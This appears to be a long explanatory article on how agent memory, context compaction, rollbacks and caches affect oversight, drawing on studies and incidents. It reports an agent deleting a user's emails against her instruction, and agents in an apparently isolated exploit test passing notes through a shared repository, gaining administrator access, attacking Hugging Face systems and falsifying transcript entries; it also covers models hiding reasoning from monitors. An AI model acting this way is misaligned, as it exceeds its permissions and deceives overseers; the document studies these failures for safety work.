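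Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and later called the move to the real one a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue believed that the agent lost the instruction then. This explanation, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes to Yue, may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files, but that one might have remained.

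The agent's own explanation adds little evidence. Yue's question about what had happened mentioned the order the agent had broken, so the agent could have apologised without knowing what the summary had left out. It then saved the order as a permanent rule in its memory file, which compaction doesn't touch. An overseer who later found only that file could easily assume the rule had been there all along.

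### Where a summary loses information

The harness counts the tokens in the working context after each reply. When the total passes a threshold, often 90 to 95 per cent of what the model can read at once, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far. It then starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. When that context fills up, the model summarises it too, including the earlier summary.

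Information is lost when the model selects what to put in the summary. If the summary omits a file's contents, the agent can read the file again, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may not exist anywhere else the agent will look. Once a summary omits that rule, the model won't have it when writing the next summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that could list, read and delete emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act without permission. The harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then said something like "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

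The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37 per cent), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8 per cent). These percentages are rough because the sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so there may have been only 20 different summaries. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction was a large part of the problem, but the agent didn't always follow the instruction when it was in the context.

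### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test using side constraints, which they defined as instructions that govern how an agent works without changing its goal, such as showing the user a draft before sending an email. They collected 150 histories of about 100,000 tokens each, split equally among ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. They added each of 15 constraints to the first user message of each history, then compacted the history into a summary. One model judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Another was given the summary and chose between two responses, only one of which respected the constraint.

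On average, the compaction methods kept 17 per cent of the constraints. Two simple methods, keeping only the last five turns and deleting less important words, kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent. Methods kept far more when the history was short, and the better ones kept about 90 per cent with 10,000 tokens of tool-using history. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start, and calling a constraint important helped somewhat.

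The 17 per cent figure probably overstates the loss in current products. Most of the models were small, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, with a constraint that had little to do with any of them. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real requests to fix software, but no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on longer work. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program that they could run but not read, under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted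 2.73. If the models that omitted more rules also wrote more of the late summaries, that could explain part of the rise.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction.

| Material | Constraints kept |
|---|---|
| Constraints added to long histories | 17% on average |
| Constraints in real requests to fix software | 28.6% at best |
| Rules against cheating, first summary | 69% on average |
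| Real coding sessions, next summary | 81% |

The 81 per cent is less reassuring for an overseer than it looks, because summaries lost 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone, compared with only 6.2 per cent of those about what to build. If the developer in the running example had told the agent in conversation not to touch the experiment results, that instruction would have been in the group most often lost.

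A good task score or a working program is poor evidence that an agent still has its rules after compaction. Forcing earlier and more frequent compaction made little difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could recover their progress from files.

An overseer also cannot assume that an agent broke a rule because its summary left the rule out. In the rebuilding task, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it, so the violation may contribute to the omission.

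### Keeping the user's words apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues found that most of the loss was avoidable. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message, pick out any constraints and add them to a list. After compaction, the harness attached the list to the summary. The lists contained between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. On the two-choice questions, the answering model respected the constraint about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time when the list was attached.

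This took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. It also helps an auditor, who can check a short list against the user's messages more easily than a long summary. But the method as described only adds constraints, so if the user later withdraws one, the list could contain both the old instruction and the new one without marking which still applies.

A harness can also shorten the context by replacing old tool results with placeholders and leaving the user's messages alone. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which agents solved as many coding problems with this method as with summarising, and infer that agents lose constraints because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. That seems plausible, but the experiment isn't good evidence for it. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it.

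### Claims that outgrow their source

Consolidation produces notes for later tasks, whereas compaction helps the agent finish the current one. The harness gives a model a stretch of conversation with each message labeled as coming from the user, the agent or a tool. The model picks out facts, preferences and rules that seem worth keeping and rewrites them as short entries. The harness then adds these to memory, sometimes merging them with older entries.

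When the model writes a note, it can leave something out, as in compaction. It can also keep a claim but drop who made it. Suppose a user says "I live in Seattle" in one conversation, and a web page says the same about the user in another. Both may become the note "The user lives in Seattle". The user's own statement is a good reason to update a delivery address, but the web page isn't. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. It can happen even when the claim is true and not malicious.

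Researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim. In one, the user stated it; in the other, it came from a tool or the agent, and the user never endorsed it. Seven models then wrote notes from the conversations, each using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems.

Some unendorsed claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining one, the model saved none of the unendorsed claims. The problem was widespread but did not affect most claims. On average, the notes omitted 74.0 per cent of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their limits, and presented 17.8 per cent with more authority than the source justified. An overseer who reads only the finished memory file cannot see the omitted claims, and about two-thirds of the unendorsed claims in the file have lost their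 limits.

When Zhan and colleagues required the models only to keep the claim, 55.8 per cent of unendorsed claims gained authority. The figure fell to 9.9 per cent when they also told the models to record who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

The next experiment tested what agents did with such notes. Each agent received a note and a request that required the stored value, such as changing a setting in the user's account. The agent was supposed to act if the user had supplied the value and hold back otherwise.

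| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note with its source in words, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

In the first row, agents acted at almost the same rate whether or not they should have. Naming the source in the note helped only a little, while a separate label made a large difference. A general warning that memories might be unreliable roughly halved both rates, so agents acted less often but were no better at telling when they should act.

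In a test that ran from conversation to action, another model found the message behind each note, and the harness stored a label based on who had sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and correct actions went from 139 to 140. With no failures in 350 cases, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be nearly 1 per cent. The result also depends on a simple policy that a direct statement from the user authorises the later action. The label would not help if the note from session 8 claimed more than the developer had said.

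### Notes that used to be true

A note that names its source and was accurate when the agent wrote it can still mislead if the facts have since changed. An append-only memory appeals to auditors because it never removes or replaces an entry, but an agent that keeps reading old entries may act on them long after they stop being true.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested how outdated lessons in memory affect a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each job. They ran 50 sequences of 160 tasks. At first the lessons in memory were correct, then conditions changed slightly, then the right choices were reversed, and finally the original conditions returned. During the reversal, the old lessons made performance worse. An agent with append-only memory succeeded in 21.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory.

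Their system, TEPA, stores each lesson under a key that identifies its subject, such as the type of task and file. When new evidence under the same key contradicts a lesson, TEPA counts a failure against it. With s successes and f failures, it estimates the lesson's reliability as

reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes a lesson if its reliability is below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would react slowly, since a lesson with ten past successes would need 25 failures before being revoked. Another rule therefore revokes a lesson if its recent success rate drops below 0.34 over at least three results. The agent can no longer retrieve a revoked lesson, but TEPA keeps it in an archive for audit. With this system, the agent succeeded in 95.0 per cent of tasks during the reversal, and most of its failures came in the first few attempts after the change.

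The agent in these tests was a fixed program, not a language model, so the result shows what happens when an agent always follows the memory it retrieves. A language model might notice that two notes conflict. In a separate test where DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed, append-only memory scored 58.3 per cent and TEPA 89.0 per cent. Replacing each old fact with the latest one also scored 89.0 per cent, so TEPA's extra mechanisms did not improve the score when updates were explicit.

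The method also needs to detect when two notes are about the same thing. "The user does not want confirmations during clean-ups" and "the results folder has the only copy of the data" don't explicitly contradict each other, and a system would probably file them under different keys. But the second is a good reason not to apply the first to that folder.

### Notes that people can read

Despite these faults, an overseer can read a text note and compare it with the message it came from. The experiments on lost constraints and authority relied on this, because judges had to read the summaries and notes to see what was missing.

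AI systems now store memories and communicate with one another largely in text. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat this as an advantage that may not last, because future systems might store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model can use directly, or learn by updating their weights between sessions. The researchers wrote the report for AISI after interviewing 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities.

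Many current memory products use vectors to search an agent's notes, but they normally keep the text too, so a person can still read what the agent retrieves. If a product stored only the vector, an overseer might know when the agent created it and which session used it, but not what it meant. Memories stored as updated weights would be even harder to interpret. Comparing snapshots of the weights could show millions of changed numbers, and there might be no separate entry for "do not ask before deleting" that anyone could inspect or remove. Researchers are developing ways to interpret a model's internal workings, but Taylor and colleagues judge that the more advanced methods aren't mature enough for most safety-critical uses.

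The experts disagreed about whether this change is coming, including whether models that reason in numbers instead of text will take over. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), as summarised by Taylor, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. It rates each for likelihood and severity in the period before AI fully automates AI research, with "likely" meaning a 55 to 75 per cent chance. The report treats any single route as uncertain but concludes that together they make a decline likely unless somebody acts to prevent it. Its ratings and conclusion are informed judgements, not measurements. Taylor's own view is that present oversight is "pretty decent", since people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

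### Reasoning that leaves less of a trace

An overseer who doubts a note would want to read the model's reasoning from when it wrote the note. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and if the reasoning from session 8 had said "the user means only temporary files", it would help to explain a broader note. But this record is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's tests of models before release and concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

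The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding how broadly to word a memory note seems much easier than solving such problems, so a capable model could do it without leaving any written explanation.

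Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested them with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide things in normal use. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and others (2026) at OpenAI found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that some kinds of training can give a model more control over what it writes. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect it to become harder to monitor models through their written reasoning as they improve.

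This weakens the case for text memory but does not defeat it. A model that can control what its reasoning contains can presumably also control what its notes contain, so a readable note may still be misleading. But an overseer can check a readable note against other evidence, such as the user's messages and the files on the machine, which is not possible with a vector.

### What a note can prove

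If the harness recorded that it loaded the note in session 21, the overseer can prove that the note's text was available to the model then. Finding the note in the memory folder is weaker evidence of this, because many systems retrieve only entries that seem relevant to a request, and the agent may have reworded the note since session 21.

An agent's notes can be false or incomplete even when the overseer can read them. If a note records that the developer wanted no confirmations, the overseer still has to find what the developer said. If the memory file has no rule about experiment results, the developer may never have given one, or a summary may have omitted it.

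The note also can't prove why the agent acted. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction, and deleted emails in two sessions where the summary had kept it. The developer's agent might have deleted the results without asking even if its memory had been empty. A later note saying it acted on the developer's preference wouldn't prove this either, because the model could have inferred that reason afterwards from the same memory file the overseer is reading.

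## What a reset or rollback leaves behind

An overseer who can't establish why an agent did something may decide to return the system to an earlier state. But a reset or rollback restores only the parts of the state that somebody thought to include, so the agent continues with a mixture of restored state and whatever was left unchanged.

Restoring even a complete snapshot can bring back the cause of the problem. Suppose the developer's laptop had taken one just before session 21. Restoring it would recover the experiment results, but also the note about not asking for confirmation and the settings file that no longer protected the results, since both were older than the snapshot. The next clean-up could delete the same directory. Going back to before session 3 would remove the note and that version of the settings file, but also six weeks of work.

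### A clean scan of an infected repository

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to remove malware from a repository before release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the repository and records a passing result. When something later goes wrong, the user rolls the files back to a snapshot from before the clean-up. The snapshot doesn't include the agent's conversation, so the conversation still contains the passing result. The agent may now release the infected version as verified, even though the snapshot is intact and the scan was genuine.

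If the snapshot dates from time c and the rollback happens at a later time r, the agent resumes from

(files at c, conversation at r, outside world at r)

In this case, the original run never had that combination at any moment. The rollback has broken what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity, which requires that any security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects carried into the resumed run fit together as they would in a valid uninterrupted run. A rollback can also restore a state that is fine in itself but allows a step that should no longer be possible, such as reusing a one-time approval to pay a bill again.

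They identify five ways for this to happen, and measured how often each one occurred.

| What goes wrong | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's record says it checked a file, but a crash has replaced the file with an unchecked template | 67.2% |
| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the code predates the fix | 28.2% |
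| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent repeats a step with a different result | A second random selection of tests misses the fault that the first one found | 67.7% |
| The agent loses the record of an outside effect | The agent requests a second login credential, and nobody keeps track of the first | 2.3% |

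The percentages come from 347 tasks run on each of five agent systems, or 1,735 runs. For each run, Wu and colleagues restored a randomly chosen snapshot with the system's own rollback function and checked what had changed. E2B, which saves the whole machine, had neither of the first two problems. LangGraph and CrewAI save only their own records, so LangGraph left out something necessary in 86 per cent of runs and CrewAI in 95 per cent. Cline and Hermes save project files separately from the conversation, and in about 70 per cent of runs the restored files and conversation came from different moments.

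These figures count hazards, many of which would never lead to a security breach. The study treats state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, a definition that covers many ordinary mistakes. The low figure for lost outside effects is also misleading, because most of the tasks used local files or simulated settings. An office agent that sends messages and makes payments would have far more opportunities to lose track of an outside effect.

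Some of the hazards come from ordinary wording. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now". If an agent saves an instruction to use the current time and a rollback restores it a week later, it refers to a different time. Writing out the date, file version or account name avoids this and makes the saved text easier to audit.

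### Deleted text in the model's cache

A rollback can fail even when the transcript no longer contains the rejected work. As a model processes text, it computes numbers for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The inference server often keeps these numbers in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. If an application deletes a rejected line of work from the transcript, the cache may still contain the numbers computed from the deleted text.

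In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this affects what an agent does. In their main experiment, an agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient after the application had rejected and deleted a line of work that named someone else. They gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining transcript. The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

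Only the cache differed between the two runs, which is good evidence that it caused the mistakes. Zhang and Yang then replaced the wrong recipient's name with neutral words that took up the same space, and all 25 mistakes disappeared, which ruled out the cache's length as the explanation.

Of the seven models, all with publicly available weights, two sent the document to the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases and three never did. Model size didn't predict how often this happened. Every model's old cache contained traces of the deleted text, so the three that never made this error might still act on those traces in a different situation.

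Zhang and Yang repeated the test with LangGraph's rollback function, which correctly removed the rejected text from the saved conversation. The document still went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph's guarantees do not cover the server's cache, and the server cannot detect that the application has rolled back the conversation. In a separate test on the same five models, telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the mistakes to 14 of 45.

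This undermines an assumption behind most logging, that a complete copy of the prompt contains all the information available to the model. The prompt didn't contain the wrong recipient's name in any of the 63 cases. A snapshot of the agent's machine wouldn't contain it either if the model runs on another company's server. This is a good reason for Shah and Kathrotia's rule that a rollback record should identify the cache as well as the files.

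The problem arises only if the application keeps using the same cache after the rollback. Some serving systems, including the widely used vLLM, look up cached numbers by matching the text of each new request, so deleted text has no effect. Zhang and Yang could not determine what commercial providers do internally. Where a repair is needed, they estimate that rebuilding one session's cache on a server with 64 users would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to rebuild everyone's.

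### Tools that stay registered

Agent frameworks keep a registry that links each tool's name to the code it runs. They may also keep a list of events, such as an error or a new message, that trigger particular code. If a program adds an entry and never removes it, the entry can remain after the session ends. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a tool for tidying data and sets it to write dates with the year first. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expecting the month first. It gets dates in the wrong format, but the log contains only a successful tool call.

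In Wang's tests, standard logs of tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors captured 25 per cent of this kind of state. Logs that also recorded changes to the registry, triggered events and their effects captured 75 per cent. The test design fixed in advance what each type of log could record, so these figures reflect the chosen faults and are weak evidence of how often real logs miss something.

A hard reset reduced the agents' deviation from normal behaviour by only a third, from 0.101 to 0.067 on Wang's scale. That result comes from nine trials per condition, and Wang has withdrawn several statistics from earlier versions of the paper because the surviving data couldn't support them. Wang built the case studies from the documented features of real frameworks, not from incidents. Wang makes a good case that registrations can survive a reset, but doesn't establish how often they do or how much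 harm results.

An operator can check for leftover entries by listing the tools and event triggers in the registry after a reset and comparing them with those in a new installation. A snapshot of the disk will include the registry only if the framework saves it to a file. If the registry exists only in a running process, restarting that process should clear it.

### Deleted memories that survive in summaries

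A developer who discovers the note from session 8 can delete it, but by then the harness may have merged it into a general profile, and the profile will still say that the developer dislikes confirmations. Ding and colleagues found that research on forgetting mostly deals with a single copy of a memory. The most common approach gradually lowers an old entry's ranking but keeps the entry in storage, where the right search will still find it. Tools that let users delete an entry generally leave the summaries based on it untouched.

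In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, had the harness write a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the secret. The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, and never did so when the agent had not received the secret. This is unsurprising, because the summaries copied their sources word for word. But three models also reconstructed between 62 and 99 per cent of secrets when memory held only separate pieces and a rule for combining them.

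When Saleh and colleagues also deleted or rebuilt every summary that came from the deleted message, they recovered no secrets in the settings they tested. Their benchmark had a perfect record of which messages went into which summary. A real harness can identify the affected summaries only if it records the sources of each summary when it writes it, so an operator who wants reliable deletion needs much the same records as an auditor.

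Copies also survive in backups, in search indexes and in parts of a database file that the software has marked as free but not overwritten. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, report that the delete function of mem0, a popular memory program, writes the old text into a history table. An auditor might find that table useful, but the user who asked for the deletion probably wouldn't want it kept. In their main test, someone with access to all the stored files could recover 70 of 71 secrets after an ordinary deletion.

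The proposed solution encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. If the system destroys the key for one message, every memory derived from it becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups that nobody has located. After the keys were destroyed, none of the 71 secrets was recoverable.

The drawback is that this also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If a memory's sources include f messages and users ask the system to forget a random share p of all messages, then

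chance that the memory survives = (1 − p)^f

A memory is lost if any message it was written from is forgotten. When 1 per cent of messages are forgotten, a memory written from four messages has a 4 per cent chance of being lost, while one written from 130 has a 73 per cent chance. Measured losses were close to this, at 3.8 per cent of memories when the model wrote them from four messages at a time and 73 per cent when it summarised whole sessions. Trust labels become useless in long contexts for the same reason. Writing memories from short stretches of conversation reduces the loss, and the system can rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain.

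Deleting a message and everything derived from it can still leave its information in place, because other messages may imply it. In *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), people designed 456 secrets and scattered clues to each through months of simulated conversation. In one kind of case, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a record of a dinner names the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the message stating each secret, along with everything derived from it, a model given the remaining clues could still work out between 85 and 99 per cent of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, the figure fell to between 39 and 76 per cent.

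Asking the agent what it remembers is a poor test of whether a deletion worked. In one MemCut configuration, the agent correctly answered questions about only 17 per cent of the deleted secrets, because its search didn't find the right clues. When given all the clues directly, the same model answered 99 per cent correctly. An overseer who removes a bad note and then tries one or two clean-up requests could be misled in the same way. But Zhang and colleagues planted several routes to each secret, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary facts that a user mentions once.

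### Notes between isolated test runs

In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated environments communicated with one another while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each run had its own container, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the containers could still fetch software from an internal package repository, and many used the same login. Agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in the repository.

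This had begun in May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note asking whether another agent had it. By early July, agents had gained administrator access to the repository, and their activity had crashed it. On 5 July OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Before evaluations resumed on 7 July, OpenAI also blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make.

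Notes appeared again on 8 July, this time in folder names instead of in files. Agents then reached the internet through the repository, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

The agents that restarted the exchange ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes existed. The model may therefore have learned to leave notes during training, and resetting a container or repairing a repository would not change its weights. The timing doesn't prove this, since a capable agent could have thought of the idea on its own. AISI's agents also left messages for one another on a public website that month.

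The incident also affects what test results can prove. Three thousand clean test runs put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent only if the runs are independent. These runs all started from fresh containers, but an agent that read the notes was acting partly on what other agents had done. Checking each container's starting image wouldn't have revealed the connection, so operators also need to list every service that more than one run can write to, including any that exist only to supply software.

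Agents can pass on goals as well as information. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately prompted an agent to have an unwanted goal, and a later agent carried it out in 71 per cent of runs. The rate was 34 per cent when a model audited the memory and 11 per cent when the agents had no memory tools.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

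The investigators relied on a copy of the part of the repository that the agents had used as their main message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow an idea from one run to another. They needed both records because the board didn't contain the agents' reasoning and a single transcript didn't show where the other agents' ideas had come from.

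To estimate how much was missing, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because containers had been reset. So the resets had removed some of the evidence about the agents, but not the messages that connected them.

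The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. It checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Recording a timestamp with each action, at about twelve bytes each, would have made this work unnecessary.

The investigators were less certain that the records were genuine. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. They saw no agent successfully delete or change messages on the board. But by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the repository, so METR could not rule out tampering. Copying the messages to separate storage as they arrived would have given the investigators a version that the agents couldn't reach.

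There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

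### Payments and messages

Rolling back the agent's own system cannot undo a payment or a sent email. The agent can at best keep an accurate record of what it has done, and a crash at the wrong moment can prevent that. If an agent pays a bill and then records the payment, a crash between the two steps may lead it to pay again. If it records the payment first, a crash before it pays may leave the bill unpaid for good.

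Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first led to an error in 90 tasks, and recording first in 93. A failure at that moment, the worst possible one, would be much rarer in practice, but the results show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. A better approach is for the agent to attach a unique identifier to each payment, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This works only if the bank supports such identifiers and the agent reuses the same one when it retries.

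Another approach is to hold back outside effects until the whole task is done. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and queues outgoing messages. It also tracks which earlier results each change or message depends on. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

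Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues based on the summary. Reading the log is necessary and sending the message is routine, but together they could expose the key. Cordon can stop the message because it has recorded that the summary came from the log.

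Chen and colleagues ran 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect took place, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably do less well against unfamiliar risks. When every risky step was approved, tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for approval, and 25.6 seconds without it.

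They also compared Cordon with Git, the version control program many developers would use to undo an agent's work. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences from the original workspace, mainly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Adding a command to delete those files removed the differences in most cases, but 3 of the 15 trials still couldn't continue because Git hadn't restored file permissions. All 15 continued with Cordon.

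Cordon might have saved the experiment results in session 21, since the deletion would have affected only the copy at first. One of its rules stops a task that deletes an unusually large number of files. But the developer had asked the agent to free up space, which normally means deleting many files, so the rule would also have stopped a legitimate clean-up. Someone would have had to review the list of files and decide whether to allow the deletion, and this developer was already tired of being asked.

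Cordon can hold back only what passes through it. If a plug-in contacts an outside service without declaring it, Cordon has to either block the plug-in or let it run without being able to undo the result. Once Cordon has released a message or payment, it can only keep a record to help someone correct a mistake, for example by requesting a refund. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a message went out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

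In some tasks, the agent has to affect the outside world before it finishes. The stock-ordering agent, for example, can't compare suppliers' quotes until it has asked for them. The operator could divide the work into shorter stages and check each one before releasing its messages. But the check at the third stage might reveal that the agent misread the manager's approval at the second, when the supplier already has the order.

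## Whether a past action can be replayed and its cause found

The right repair depends on what caused the damage. If the note from session 8 led the developer's agent to delete the experiment results in session 21, the developer can remove the note and keep the rest of the six weeks' work. If the model would have deleted the results anyway, removing the note won't help. Someone has to run the agent again without the note to find out which is true.

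### Recording only what the computer can't work out

Programmers have solved part of this problem for ordinary software. A processor given the same instructions and data produces the same result every time, so a recorder only needs to save a copy of the starting state and whatever the program couldn't have computed for itself, such as keystrokes, network messages, clock readings and the exact moment of each interruption. To replay the run, the computer starts from the copy, runs the program again, and supplies each recorded input at the same point as before.

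In 2002 the University of Michigan group that later built BackTracker applied this to a whole computer with a system called ReVirt. It ran the operating system inside a virtual machine and kept the log outside, so an intruder who took over the operating system couldn't switch off the logging. Logging slowed programs by at most 8 per cent, although the virtual machine slowed some by up to 58 per cent. A day of ordinary desktop use produced 0.2 gigabytes of log, so six weeks would produce about 8 gigabytes, compared with at least 42 for the system logs that provenance researchers collect. The log would be larger on a laptop today, because ReVirt has to save everything that arrives over the network and a laptop now downloads far more than a desktop did in 2002.

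A later tool, rr, records chosen programs instead of the whole machine. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* that when a program reads a file through the operating system, rr saves the data returned. During replay, rr copies the saved data into the program's memory instead of opening the file again. Using rr less than doubles the running time of programs that do little in parallel. Highly parallel programs slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time.

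If rr had recorded the disk-cleaning package in session 21, an overseer could replay the run and watch the package read its settings file and classify the results directory as unused. Neither the transcript nor a diff of the disk would show that step.

### Why the model is harder to run again

The harness is an ordinary program, and it receives the model's replies like any other input. A recorder can therefore replay an agent's session by giving the harness the saved replies, which is much easier than getting the model to produce them again.

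A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. To make replies repeatable, an operator who runs the model can record the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, or set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. On most servers, the same request can still produce different replies even at temperature zero. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes sending a model the same request 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different replies.

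The differences arise because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how the batch size changes the order. With one request, a chip may split a sum between two processors and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, it has enough work to give each processor whole requests, and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. The results usually differ only slightly, but sometimes the difference changes which token the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. The agent's own records can't explain such a difference, because it depends on other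 users' requests to the server at the time.

The operator can prevent this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 replies were identical. However, this method slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for its version, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines' original. The method can also slow other users' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling 11 requests fell by 56 per cent when one of them had to be reproducible. The paper suggests that this may be why operators use the method mainly for debugging and verification.

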